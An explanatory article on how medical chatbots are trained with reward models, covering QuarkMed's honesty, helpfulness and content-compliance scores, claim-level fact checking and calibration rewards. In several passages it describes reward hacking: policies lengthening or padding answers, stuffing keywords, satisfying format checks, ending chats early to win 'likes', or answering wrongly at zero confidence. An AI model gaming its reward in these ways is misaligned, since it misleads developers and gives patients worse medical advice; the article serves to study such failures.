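# Reward models for medical chatbots: scoring honesty, helpfulness and content compliance, and balancing them

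## What does a reward model do, and why would a medical chatbot need several?

A medical chatbot is a language model that people consult about symptoms, medicines, test results and treatment. Its developers first train it to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing, then fine-tune it on example answers so that it responds to questions. Many then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers, an automatic procedure scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Engineers call the language model being trained the policy. A reward model is a separate model that reads a question and an answer and returns the score.

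An answer to a health question has to be medically correct, useful to the person who asked, and within the operator's rules on content and presentation. The Chinese technology company Alibaba scores these requirements separately in QuarkMed, the medical model behind its Quark service. *QuarkMed Medical Foundation Model Technical Report* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2025) calls the three scores honesty, helpfulness and content compliance. The hard parts are making each score measure the right thing and combining the scores so that one does not improve at another's expense.

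### Learning a score from comparisons

People can usually tell which of two replies to a worried parent they prefer, even though nobody can write a formula for a good one. Reward modelling starts from these judgements. Developers collect questions, have one or more language models write several answers to each, and show the answers to annotators two at a time. Each comparison produces a preference pair, which consists of two answers to the same question and a label marking the better one or a tie.

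To turn such labels into numbers, most developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the gap between their scores. Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ProMedical*, a paper on medical reward modelling from Xunfei Healthcare Technology, write the chance that answer $y_w$ beats answer $y_l$ on question $q$ as

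$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid q) = \sigma\big(r(q,y_w) - r(q,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score and $\sigma$ squeezes any gap, however large, into a probability between 0 and 1. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a chance of $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

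Training fits the reward model's scores to the annotators' labels. For each pair, the algorithm computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model currently gives to the annotator's choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the model scores the chosen answer one point above the other, and 1.31 if it scores it one point below. The algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the penalty, making larger adjustments for pairs that the model ranks incorrectly. After training on enough pairs, the model can score answers that no annotator has seen.

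The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score would leave each probability unchanged. For the same reason, a 4 from one reward model isn't comparable to a 4 from another. A reward model also learns anything that distinguishes preferred answers from rejected ones in its training pairs, whether or not the annotators had it in mind. If they tend to choose the longer answer, the model learns to score answers higher for being longer.

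### From scores to a better policy

Once trained, a reward model can score as many answers as the policy can write, and developers use those scores to change the policy. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) describes the usual sequence, called reinforcement learning from human feedback: developers fine-tune the policy on demonstrations, train a reward model on human preferences, and then optimise the policy against that reward model. Older algorithms for the last step often train another model, a critic, to estimate how much reward to expect. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) instead scores a group of answers to the same question and compares each score with the group's average. *Medical Reasoning in the Era of LLMs* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that removing the critic considerably reduces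 memory use.

Suppose someone asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen alongside warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting. (In general it is not, because the combination raises the risk of bleeding.) The policy writes four answers, and the reward model scores them 1, 2, 2 and 3. Each answer then receives an advantage, which Gu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical-R1*, a paper that extends GRPO for clinical reasoning, write as

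$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

with $G$ the number of answers in the group. Here the mean is 2 and the standard deviation about 0.71, so the advantages come out at −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. The algorithm makes the wording of the last answer more probable and that of the first less probable, and the two average answers exert no pull either way. A further term, the KL penalty, charges the policy for drifting away from the model it started as. Without such a brake, Srivastava and Aggarwal explain, a policy can degenerate into gibberish that happens to exploit flaws in the reward.

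When all the answers in a group earn the same score, none scores above the average, so the policy learns nothing from the question. Li and colleagues therefore drop questions that their policy has already mastered, which they say made training about 20% more efficient. In the later stage of training, they also favour prompts whose sampled answers differ widely in score.

The drawback of dividing by the standard deviation is that small differences in score can count as much as large ones. Scores of 2.00, 2.01, 2.01 and 2.02 produce the same four advantages as 1, 2, 2 and 3. A difference that may be only noise in the reward model then pushes the policy as hard as the difference between a dangerous answer and a sound one.

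### Checkable answers and reward hacking

Some medical questions need no learned reward model because the correct answer is already recorded. An exam question has a correct option, and a diagnosis has a code in the International Classification of Diseases. A verifier, which may be a few lines of code, compares the policy's answer with the record and returns a reward, in the simplest case 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A reward model, by contrast, can only estimate what annotators would have preferred.

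Most medical questions have no automatic verifier, as Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quark Medical Alignment*, Alibaba's second paper on training the Quark medical model. The right answer depends on the patient's history, test results and how the illness develops, while guidelines change over time and differ between regions and institutions. Li and colleagues saw the effect in their own system, where reinforcement learning helped most when an answer ended in something discrete, such as a diagnosis code. It improved counselling, lifestyle advice and long-term care planning less, and those are a large part of what people want from a medical chatbot.

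Every automatic score is also open to reward hacking, where the score rises but the quality it is meant to measure does not. This can happen without any intent on the policy's part, because the training algorithm reinforces whatever scored well. If the scorer overvalues some feature of an answer, the policy's answers drift towards that feature. In QuarkMed's training, the feature was length. Xu and colleagues met a similar problem with checklists of medical points, which long, circular answers could satisfy by containing many keywords. They also report that when developers train a chatbot directly for users' "likes", some models broke off conversations early, or said "Bye!" up to four times as often as before.

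Verifiers can fail in the same way. A reward for choosing the correct exam option doesn't measure the reasoning behind the choice, and Gu and colleagues complain that policies trained this way often produce fragmentary or shortcut explanations. Adding a reward term for reasoning helps only if the term actually measures reasoning. Ma and colleagues describe a composite medical reward whose logic component relies on rule-based format checks, such as whether the answer has the right tags. They warn that a policy can learn to satisfy such rules through formatting without improving its medical logic.

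### Why one overall score misleads in medicine

Suppose one answer to the warfarin question is warm and well organised but says ibuprofen is fine with food, while another is curt but warns of bleeding. An annotator without medical training may well prefer the first, and the reward model would then learn to score similar answers higher. Xu and colleagues say this is a general fault of preference labels, which tend to favour fluency and readability over clinical correctness and safety. Geng and colleagues likewise warn that models trained on such labels treat fluency as a sign of safety.

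Physicians would catch the error, but they are expensive and do not always agree. A clinical question often has several reasonable wordings and more than one course of treatment, so Xu and colleagues consider it hard to get consistent rankings even from qualified annotators. Separate scores reduce the expense because some dimensions take less expertise to label. Li and colleagues found helpfulness relatively straightforward to label because its criteria are close to everyday intuition. Factual errors were expensive to annotate by hand, so the team built a procedure to get more use from a limited number of expert labels.

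Separate labels also keep annotators' conflicting preferences about answer length apart. Xu and colleagues found that their annotators tended to prefer shorter answers when judging correctness and longer ones when judging completeness. They report that a reward model trained on both kinds of label without correction easily learns to treat longer answers as better.

A single number, or scalar, also obscures the reason behind a preference, a problem Geng and colleagues call scalar conflation. A low overall score doesn't show whether the answer contained a wrong dose, ignored half the question or rambled. The developer therefore cannot tell which training data to repair, and the policy gets no signal about which part of the answer to change.

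In principle, enough overall verdicts from physicians might teach a single reward model all it needs, since physicians already weigh accuracy against clarity when they judge an answer. Geng and colleagues argue that this would be inefficient, because clinical pitfalls are many and individually rare, and a bare "better" or "worse" doesn't include the reason for the verdict. Their argument is plausible, but it rests on the cost of expert labour and would be weaker for a developer with an unlimited supply of physicians.

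Developers who use several reward models must still decide how much each dimension should count. GRPO needs one number per answer, so they have to combine the scores before using them to train the policy. If one answer earns 3 for accuracy and 1 for usefulness, and another earns 1 for accuracy and 3 for usefulness, a plain sum gives both of them 4, and training does not favour the more accurate one. Because the scores are separate, developers can see this and intervene. They can give accuracy a larger weight, which is the number its score is multiplied by, or set a gate, a rule that cancels or caps the whole reward when an answer fails one criterion.

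The case for several scores rests more on such reasoning than on experiments, though there is some direct evidence. Gu and colleagues trained the same three-billion-parameter model twice, once with a reward for correct answers and basic format, and once with added rewards for the structure and coherence of the reasoning. They report that the second version lost no accuracy and gave explanations that language models judged more faithful and more thorough.

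### QuarkMed's two stages

QuarkMed, a language model with 32 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), combines both kinds of reward. After fine-tuning, Li and colleagues trained it with two rounds of reinforcement learning, both using GRPO.

The first round uses only tasks with a checkable answer. The training set contains 27,000 medical exam questions, 16,000 diagnoses, 16,000 cases of choosing laboratory tests or scans, and 10,000 of choosing drugs. Exact matching is enough to check the exam questions. For diagnosis, the verifier first compares disease codes, then uses a model to handle synonyms and incomplete labels, since a strict comparison would reject a correct diagnosis worded differently. Combining the two methods improved diagnosis by 3 percentage points over rules alone.

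In the developer's own tests, the first-round model ranked the correct disease first 86% of the time, compared with 75% for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from early 2025. On Chinese professional examinations, QuarkMed led at the junior and senior levels but trailed DeepSeek-R1 at the two levels in between.

The second round is meant to bring the model's general answers into line with what people want. It uses the reward models for honesty and helpfulness, together with a verifier for content compliance. Li and colleagues used about 80,000 prompts. Roughly 60,000 required medical reasoning and 20,000 were general questions from online logs, so most were reasoning problems even though this round is for general alignment. For each prompt, the policy wrote eight answers, and "the appropriate reward models or the General Verifier" scored them. The report gives no weights for combining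 the scores.

Li and colleagues also tried Direct Preference Optimization, a simpler method that trains on pairs of answers. They paired the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt. On a five-point overall scale, GRPO scored 3.84, DeepSeek-R1 3.60 and Direct Preference Optimization 3.49. The team does not state how many questions it used or which graders scored the answers, so these figures are only weak evidence for the choice of algorithm.

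Alongside the three main dimensions, a fourth reward scores consistency. Models such as QuarkMed write out their reasoning before giving a final summary, and the two can disagree. For example, the reasoning may rule out a drug that the summary recommends. The consistency reward comes from a model that compares the two. A large language model labelled the training examples for this reward model, another model corrected the labels, and repeated rounds of active learning selected the examples most worth labelling next. Li and colleagues report that examples refined in this way reach a consistency score "of over 80", but they do not give the scale.

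Consistency in this sense is useful because a reader who checks the reasoning should find the grounds for the advice there. But a consistent answer can still be wrong, because it can reason validly from a false premise.

### Names that mislead

The honesty reward in QuarkMed measures an answer's medical accuracy, although most readers would take an honest chatbot to be one that admits what it does not know. Xu and colleagues mostly call this quality "correctness", but still label the reward "honesty" in their training records.

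*CLINIC* (Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues, 2025) uses "honesty" in the other sense. It is a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions in 15 languages, for the trustworthiness of language models in health care. In its honesty test, the model answers multiple-choice questions with an instruction to abstain when unsure, and the score is how often it abstains instead of giving a wrong answer. "Abstention" would be a clearer name for what this measures. CLINIC tests factual accuracy separately, under the heading of hallucination.

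A model can do well on one of the two qualities and badly on the other. Phi-4mini, a small general-purpose model, had the lowest hallucination accuracy of the 13 models in every group of languages, but its abstention rate was about 91% in the middle group (Russian, Vietnamese and Bengali). Three specialised medical models scored only 40 to 42% there, often answering despite being uncertain. Neither measure is enough alone, since a chatbot that replied "unsure" to everything would have a perfect abstention rate.

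QuarkMed's honesty score therefore does not guarantee that the chatbot will decline to answer when it is unsure. Li and colleagues list the expression of uncertainty among the qualities their verifiers capture incompletely.

Li and colleagues use "content compliance" to mean a check on style and formatting in particular settings, such as health notes. This term, too, could be misread, because it suggests compliance with the law, or at least with the rule that a chatbot must not diagnose or prescribe. Xu and colleagues do list limits on diagnosis and prescription among the demands on a medical model, but they put prohibitions such as the one on diagnosis in their expert checklists. Their format category covers highlighting, tables and the citation of authoritative sources.

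Helpfulness is the term closest to its everyday meaning, but papers differ on what it covers. In QuarkMed, it amounts to what annotators preferred when they compared answers to real users' questions. Xu and colleagues divide it into six parts, including harmlessness, which means the absence of risky, illegal or unethical content. QuarkMed has no reward model called harmlessness in its second round, although the team grades finished answers for it. Geng and colleagues treat safety as a separate dimension.

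The vocabulary dates from 2021 and 2022, when researchers at the AI company Anthropic popularised the aim of an assistant that is "helpful, honest and harmless". Both Quark papers cite the group's 2022 paper *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Yuntao Bai and colleagues. QuarkMed keeps helpfulness and honesty but has content compliance in place of harmlessness. Compliance doesn't guarantee harmlessness, since an answer can obey every formatting rule and still injure someone.

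Even "consistency" means different things in different papers. Ghosh and colleagues use it to mean that a model gives the same answer when a question mentions a risk factor and then rules it out. In Clinical-R1, it is the share of a response's tokens that count as effective, which is meant to discourage irrelevant text and sudden switches into another language. Gu and colleagues also call their aims accuracy, faithfulness and comprehensiveness but give their reward terms different names. The table uses the names of the reward terms.

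| System | Described by | Dimensions, as named there |
|---|---|---|
| QuarkMed | Li and colleagues | Honesty; helpfulness; content compliance; also consistency |
| Quark Medical Alignment | Xu and colleagues | Foundational capabilities (correctness, usefulness); expert knowledge; user feedback; format |
| ProMedical | Geng and colleagues | Proficiency; excellence; safety |
| Clinical-R1 | Gu and colleagues | Accuracy; clinical reasoning; consistency |

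## How is factual honesty turned into a score?

To check a medical answer for factual errors, a physician has to read every sentence, look up whatever she does not remember, and decide whether each error matters. QuarkMed's second round of training produces about 640,000 answers in a single pass, eight for each prompt, which is more than any team of physicians could read. A reward for honesty, which in the Quark papers means medical accuracy, therefore has to use a small number of expert judgements to score a very large number of answers.

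### QuarkMed's honesty loop

Li and colleagues start with a generative reward model, a language model that writes out its reasoning about an answer before scoring it. They trained it on manually corrected examples, each pairing a chain of reasoning with the score it should lead to. If an answer describes ibuprofen as safe to take with warfarin, the model should write that the combination raises the risk of bleeding and then assign a low score.

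The team then has this model score several candidate answers to the same question. They use the differences in score to form preference pairs, filter them, and mix them with human-labelled pairs. On this mixture they train a second reward model, a Bradley–Terry model that outputs a single number without written reasoning. Li and colleagues don't explain why they need both models. The reason is probably speed, since writing a paragraph about each of 640,000 answers takes much longer than only scoring them.

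The Bradley–Terry model then scores new candidates, and annotators relabel those whose scores look wrong or ambiguous. Their corrections go into the training data for both models, and the cycle repeats. The team used the same active learning method for its consistency reward.

The loop saves expert time, but it can also preserve a mistake. If the generative model treats an outdated dose as correct, it will prefer answers that contain the dose, and the Bradley–Terry model will learn that preference from the pairs. Its scores for those answers will be neither low nor ambiguous, so the answers won't be marked for review unless a person happens to notice the error. Li and colleagues do not describe how they find such confident errors, or report the number of expert labels or the accuracy of the finished honesty model.

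On a three-point honesty scale, QuarkMed trained with GRPO scored 2.40, compared with 2.24 for DeepSeek-R1 and 2.16 for the version trained with Direct Preference Optimization. Honesty was still the lowest of the GRPO version's six three-point scores, below even comprehensiveness at 2.56.

### Whole answers, and the pairs that tie

In the 2026 paper, Xu and colleagues check the correctness of whole answers, single claims and single words. They keep a Bradley–Terry model for whole answers, but the expert labels caused a difficulty because the experts saw no significant difference in correctness between the two answers in up to half of the pairs.

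Developers usually throw such ties away. That wastes expensive work, and it leaves a training set made up mostly of pairs that are easy to tell apart. Xu and colleagues instead add a term to the training penalty for each tied pair $y_1, y_2$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{same}} = -\log \sigma\big(\,|r(q,y_1) - r(q,y_2)|\,\big)$$

The total penalty is the ordinary Bradley–Terry term plus $\lambda$ times this term, where $\lambda$ sets how much ties count. If physicians find two answers equally accurate, the reward model should give them nearly equal scores. Xu and colleagues state this aim in a later passage on helpfulness, where they say the difference between the scores should shrink towards zero.

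The printed formula does the opposite, because training lowers the penalty and the penalty falls as the gap grows (middle column of the table). The right-hand column shows the result with a minus sign before the gap, inside $\sigma$.

| Gap between the two tied scores | Penalty as printed | Penalty with the minus sign added |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 2.13 |
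| 3 | 0.05 | 3.05 |

The printed version penalises two tied answers most when their scores are equal, and pushes the scores apart most strongly when they are almost equal. The ordinary Bradley–Terry term also gives a penalty of 0.31 when the experts' chosen answer leads by one point. The printed term therefore treats whichever tied answer scores higher as if the experts had preferred it. Adding the minus sign reverses this, so the penalty is smallest when the scores are equal.

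A misprint seems the most likely explanation. Xu and colleagues report that the extra term improved accuracy on medical correctness by 1 to 2%, which would be strange if their code had pushed the scores of tied answers apart. But the gain is too small to prove what the code did. Anyone who copies the formula from the paper will train the wrong behaviour.

The team tested ties in more detail on its helpfulness reward model, with mixed results. Adding 500 ties to 3,500 preference pairs from multi-turn conversations raised accuracy on such conversations from 76.65% to 79.64%. With 1,000 ties, accuracy fell to 74.56%, and with 2,300 it was 75.12%. Xu and colleagues conclude that too many ties dilute the signal, and they recommend a ratio between 3:1 and 4:1. If they mean the ratio of ordinary pairs to ties, the advice fits their results poorly, because the run with a ratio of 3.5:1 did worst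 and the best run had a ratio of 7:1.

The paper highlights a group of test sets on precautions where adding 500 ties raised accuracy from 68.36% to 69.00%, but the overall average in the same comparison fell from 71.91% to 70.98%. Ties probably hold useful information, but these experiments don't show how much of it the added term recovers.

The team also uses stronger language models, such as Google's Gemini 3 Pro, to check answers for flaws and generate artificial preference pairs. Training starts with these cheap pairs and ends with the experts' own. Annotators record whether one answer is clearly or only slightly better, which should help the reward model distinguish dangerous errors from trivial ones. However, a score for the whole answer cannot show where an error is, and the reward model is more reliable on some kinds of question than on others.

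### Checking one claim at a time

Fact-checkers usually check a text statement by statement, and Xu and colleagues automated this. A language model, the extractor, first breaks the answer into atomic assertions, each a self-contained sentence that makes one medical claim. For example, it might split "ibuprofen is fine with warfarin as long as you take it with food" into two assertions, one that the drugs are safe together and another that food removes the risk.

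The extractor can itself invent claims or produce too many, so the team trained it with reinforcement learning as well. It gains reward for claims that overlap with those human annotators extracted and are supported by the original text, and loses reward for excessive or badly formatted output. Training with GRPO was unstable because single tokens could trigger very large updates, so the team switched to a related algorithm that averages over the whole output.

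For each claim, a search module retrieves documents from authoritative medical databases. A second model, the assertion judge, compares the claim with the documents, writes out its reasoning and gives a verdict. It repeats this several times, and the majority verdict is used. For claims that involve complex clinical logic, another judge checks the policy's reasoning, for instance whether it advises a consultation before a prescription. Claims that pass this check count for more in the reward.

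Adding the judging step had uneven effects:

| Test set | Claim-based reward model alone | With the judge added |
|---|---|---|
| Random samples | 50.94% | 51.35% |
| Drug questions | 53.75% | 61.25% |
| Hard cases | 62.83% | 56.97% |
| Macro average | 60.32% | 56.10% |

The gain on drug items matters because a wrong dose or a missed interaction can injure someone directly, but it may rest on few examples. Both drug percentages are exact multiples of 1/80, so the test set could have as few as 80 items, in which case the judge got a net six more right. Xu and colleagues report a slight loss on general, non-factual instructions, but in the table the score falls by nearly six points on the hard cases and more than four on the macro average.

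#### How often the judge is wrong

Tests of the judge alone partly explain this. The judge, a model with four billion parameters, identified only 34.55% of the incorrect claims in about 3,500 samples. When it labelled a claim incorrect, it was right 55.88% of the time. It accepted 91.56% of the correct claims.

If an answer contains ten claims, two of them false, the judge at these rates will reject an average of about 0.7 false claims and 0.7 true ones. The policy therefore loses reward for true claims about as often as for false ones, and a gate that cancelled the whole reward after a single rejected claim would do so because of a true claim almost as often as because of a false one.

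Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the judge misses subtle errors. It also causes mistaken penalties, because 44% of the claims it rejects are true. They say the policy is protected from such penalties because 88.07% of the claims the judge accepts are correct, but that figure doesn't cover rejected claims. It is also hard to reconcile with the published error rates, which would put it nearer 82% if every claim received one of two verdicts.

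In *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?*, Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) at Johns Hopkins University tested whether a larger judge with a better search engine would solve the problem. They used a collection of 540 medical questions with long answers, in which clinicians had marked false passages in their own specialties, mental health and prenatal care. The main analysis used a subset whose labels five practising clinicians had double-checked. The judge was OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which used the best of four retrieval methods to search 30.3 million passages from research papers and medical textbooks.

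This much stronger system found 25.6% of the errors that the clinicians had marked, and 56.4% of its flags were correct. These figures are similar to those for Alibaba's small judge, but the two tests use different data, so they don't show which system is better. The same pipeline caught 81.4% of the refuted claims in SciFact, a set of scientific claims that experts wrote from published research. It caught only 37.5% and 33.7% in HealthVer and CovidFact, two collections of everyday health claims. The team links these weaker results to gaps in its document collection, since much of the evidence for such claims comes from news articles and other web pages.

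Huang and colleagues tried replacing the fixed collection with live web search, but this lowered the share of errors found to between 15% and 17%. Raising GPT-5.4's reasoning effort from low to high used about eight times as many tokens but left the share at 25.6%. Mistral Small 3, a small older model, found the most errors, 34.9%. However, only 64% of its reasoning traces were sound, compared with 89% for GPT-5.4, so the team attributes much of Mistral's success to luck.

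Matching a claim to its evidence is much of the difficulty. For example, the claim may be that adults can take 400 mg of ibuprofen every six hours, while the best passage gives a dose per kilogram of body weight, so the judge has to convert units and guess the patient's weight. Other claims hold only for some patients, or follow only from two passages read together. Among other criteria, the team required good evidence to concern the right patients and to affirm or contradict the claim. Only 14.5% of the passages from the best retrieval method met every criterion.

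#### What to do with claims that nobody can verify

When the search finds nothing decisive, the reward needs a rule for the leftover claims. The makers of another Chinese medical model, in *Baichuan-M3* (2026), chose a strict one. Their verifier labels each claim supported, refuted or uncertain, and an uncertain claim costs the policy as much as a refuted one. The reward is

$$R_{\text{fact}} = -\frac{\sum_k w_k\, I_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

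where $I_k$ is 1 if claim $k$ is refuted or uncertain and 0 if it is supported, and $w_k$ is the claim's importance. (The published formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero.) An answer with nothing wrong scores 0, and one with no supported claims scores −1.

When Huang and colleagues counted claims with missing or conflicting evidence as errors, as well as refuted claims, the share of real errors they found rose from 25.6% to 55.8%. Precision fell from 56.4% to 47.1%, so more than half of the claims flagged were not real errors. Used as a training signal, this stricter rule would discourage a good deal of sound advice that is too ordinary for anyone to have published evidence on it.

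*G-CARL* (2026), which describes a system for explaining medical reports to patients, uses the more lenient approach. Its verifier first looks for evidence that contradicts a claim, and it does not penalize valid common-sense statements just because the search finds no explicit support for them. It also gives no credit for true but irrelevant statements, since a policy could otherwise add them to raise its score.

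If the penalty is the share of claims that are false, a model can lower it by padding its answer. An answer with two false claims out of five has an error rate of 40%, and adding fifteen true but pointless claims brings the rate down to 10% without correcting anything. To prevent this, the Baichuan team groups claims with the same meaning and counts each group once. It also weights each claim by its similarity to the closest sentence in the answer, which is supposed to make core statements count for more than marginal ones.

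The grouping should stop a policy from raising its score by repeating itself. The weights look less effective, because a trivial claim also closely resembles the sentence it came from and will usually receive a high weight. Adding fifteen different claims that are trivial but true would therefore still dilute the penalty.

Strict penalties can also shorten answers, because making fewer claims is the safest way to avoid a false one. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) compares two general-purpose factuality rewards. One measures the share of claims that retrieved evidence supports, and adds credit for detail and relevance so that very short answers don't score best. The other is all-or-nothing and depends only on whether the answer contradicts the retrieved documents.

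A related worry is that models will become vague. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) rewarded a medical model when retrieved evidence supported its reasoning, then checked whether the model had become evasive. The model named 2.3 specific medical entities per sentence, compared with 2.1 for a version rewarded only for the final result. This is some evidence against vague wording within sentences, but a count per sentence can't show whether the model left out whole topics.

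Checking also takes a lot of computation, because a single training step can produce thousands of claims. *Baichuan-M3* describes a store of earlier verdicts that the system reuses when a new claim has the same meaning as an old one. Once the store had grown, it handled about 80% of claims and cut outside searches by about 85%. The developers concede that the matching can confuse claims that differ only slightly in dosage. This is a serious flaw in medicine, because one extra zero in an instruction can mean a tenfold overdose.

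### The drop in confidence at a single word

The third check uses no outside evidence. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns each a probability. Xu and colleagues look for places where that probability drops sharply, on the theory that a model's confidence stays high until it inserts an invented fact.

They work with logarithms of probabilities, which are zero for certainty and increasingly negative for less likely tokens. A simple detector would flag every token below a fixed cutoff, such as −10. But rare medical terms have low probabilities even when they are correct, and a fixed cutoff would punish precise professional language. The proposed measure, the context-relative drop, compares a term with its own sentence:

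$$D(E) = \ell_{\text{lowest}}(E) - \ell_{\text{average}}(S)$$

Here $E$ is the medical term, $S$ is the sentence containing it, and $\ell$ is a token's log probability. The first part is the log probability of the term's least likely token, and the second is the average over all the tokens in the sentence. A large negative result means that the model gave at least part of the term a much lower probability than the words around it.

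In one example from Xu and colleagues, the false sentence "Sodium guaiacol sulfate is a surfactant" has an average of −1.13, but the least likely token in the chemical's name has −19.41. This drop of −18.28 triggers an alarm. In another example, a sentence saying that a patient's ulcerative colitis is in its active phase has an average of −1.70, and the term's lowest value is −3.40. The drop is only −1.70, so the system raises no alarm.

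The examples illustrate the arithmetic but not the advantage over a fixed cutoff, because a cutoff of −10 would also flag −19.41 and pass −3.40. The two methods would give different results for, say, a correct but obscure sentence with an average of −6 and a term at −11. The fixed cutoff would flag that term, while the relative drop is only −5.

The larger limitation is that the measure reflects the model's confidence, not whether a statement is true. If the training data repeated a medical myth often enough, the model will state it with no drop in confidence. The measure can also flag correct statements. A sentence listing causes of a cough could properly continue with any of a dozen diseases, so the model gives each one a fairly low probability, including the one it picks.

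The team turns token probabilities into a score for a whole answer by averaging the 20 lowest values, a method they call Bot-20. Adding up all the values would penalize long answers. The best version of Bot-20 was 66.22% accurate, and Xu and colleagues say such methods fall slightly short of their Bradley–Terry model. They also say it consistently helps to subtract the probabilities that an earlier version of the model gave to the same tokens. In their table, however, subtraction helped Bot-20 in two of the four matched comparisons and hurt it in the other two. The table has no accuracy figure for the context-relative drop itself, which may be most useful for showing a human reviewer where to look.

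### Do accuracy scores teach a model to admit uncertainty?

All these scores measure whether an answer is right, but not whether it expressed the right level of confidence. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. A guess with a 5% chance of being right then has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance, so training will reinforce guessing.

Li and colleagues noticed that QuarkMed was more likely to qualify its statements when it could consult retrieved documents that disagreed with each other. They credit the retrieved text for this, not the honesty reward, and they list rewards for "calibrated deferral" among future improvements. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct. *Trustworthy Medical Question Answering* (2025), a survey,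 notes that confident errors are dangerous and that constant doubt makes a system hard to use. A common measure of calibration is expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy.

#### Asking for caution without training it

*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tests whether telling a model the penalty for a wrong answer is enough to make it abstain when unsure. The researchers gave 11 language models 1,273 questions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, under five penalty conditions and told the models to maximise their expected reward. With a penalty of 25 for a wrong answer, a reward of 1 for a right one and 0 for abstaining, a model should answer only if it is more than 25/26, or about 96%, sure.

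No model abstained on any question in any condition. Once the penalty reached 5, every model's average reward was below zero, so each would have scored higher by refusing the entire exam. Some of the same models did abstain on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. GPT-4o declined 20.76% of these at a penalty of 100. The researchers suggest that harder questions make uncertainty easier for the models to detect. This is a concern in medicine, where the most harmful mistakes may be on questions that seem easy.

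Abstention can also depend on factors unrelated to medical knowledge. In the tests by Ghosh and colleagues, Phi-4mini abstained about 91% of the time in the middle group of languages, but 24.5% of the time in Swahili, Hausa, Nepali and Somali. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) introduces a medical benchmark that adds an explicit option to abstain and removes necessary context from some questions. Adding the option usually made models more uncertain, but it did not always have this effect on some large or closed models, including GPT-4.1.

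#### Rewards for abstention and for calibration

The simplest way to change the incentive in training is to give 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and something in between for "I don't know". If "I don't know" earns 0.3, the chatbot gets the highest expected score by answering only when its chance of being right exceeds 30%.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani et al., MIT, 2025) objects that this teaches the policy only which side of the threshold a question falls on. The policy has no reason to distinguish an answer that is 35% likely to be right from one that is 95% likely, though the difference would matter a great deal to a patient. The paper adds that a policy that learns early to abstain on hard questions may stop attempting them and so never improve.

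Their alternative has the policy state a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1 with every answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical overview, gives the reward as

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard way to grade probability forecasts. A correct answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99. A wrong one at 90% earns −0.81, but a wrong one at 10% loses only 0.01.

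A policy maximizes its expected reward under this rule by stating its true confidence. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. A policy that states 60% has an expected reward of 0.36, while one that states 95% has an expected reward of about 0.24. In general, a policy with chance $p$ of being right does best by stating $q = p$, which gives an expected reward of $p^2$. That value rises with $p$, so the policy still gains by becoming more accurate.

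Under this rule, correct and wrong answers both earn 0 when given with zero confidence. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) warns that this overlap may make training sensitive to the mix of questions. It proposes a version in which every correct answer earns at least 1 and no wrong answer earns more than 0.

#### An experiment with different rewards

The correctness term is essential. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compares the accuracy and calibration of a language model after training under several different rewards. The questions were general, not medical. The table shows some of the results, and its last column is calculated from the published accuracy and calibration bias.

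| Reward used in training | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 31.2% | 0.528 | 83.9% |
| Correctness only | 43.9% | 0.457 | 89.5% |
| Brier score only | 0.6% | 0.009 | 1.4% |
| Logarithmic score only | 0.1% | 0.005 | 0.6% |
| "Brier-2" | 62.8% | 0.124 | 75.1% |
| "Log-1" | 72.5% | 0.061 | 78.5% |

Rewarding correctness alone made the model both more accurate and more confident. It was right 44% of the time, but its stated confidence was about 90%, and the reward did nothing to discourage this overconfidence.

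Rewarding calibration alone produced the best calibration in the table, but the model was useless because it gave wrong answers and correctly reported almost no confidence in them. A developer who looked only at calibration error would therefore pick the worst models here. Damani and colleagues saw the same failure, with empty or trivial answers given at zero confidence.

Judging by their names and the paper's other measures, the last two rows combine calibration with credit for correctness. "Log-1" had the best accuracy and a much lower calibration error than the model trained on correctness alone. This is a little surprising, because *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* warns against logarithmic scores. Their penalties have no limit, so a policy could learn to give deliberately wrong answers at zero confidence instead of honest attempts. If a correct answer adds 1 point to a plain logarithmic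 score, an answer with a 50% chance of being right has an expected reward of about −0.19, compared with 0 for a deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence. The model didn't learn to fail deliberately in this run, but the risk may depend on how hard the questions are.

The 29-point lead in accuracy over training on correctness alone may be misleading. A model rewarded only for correctness should become accurate, so that run may simply have trained badly. The improvement in calibration is easier to believe, because a reward for correctness alone does not score stated confidence.

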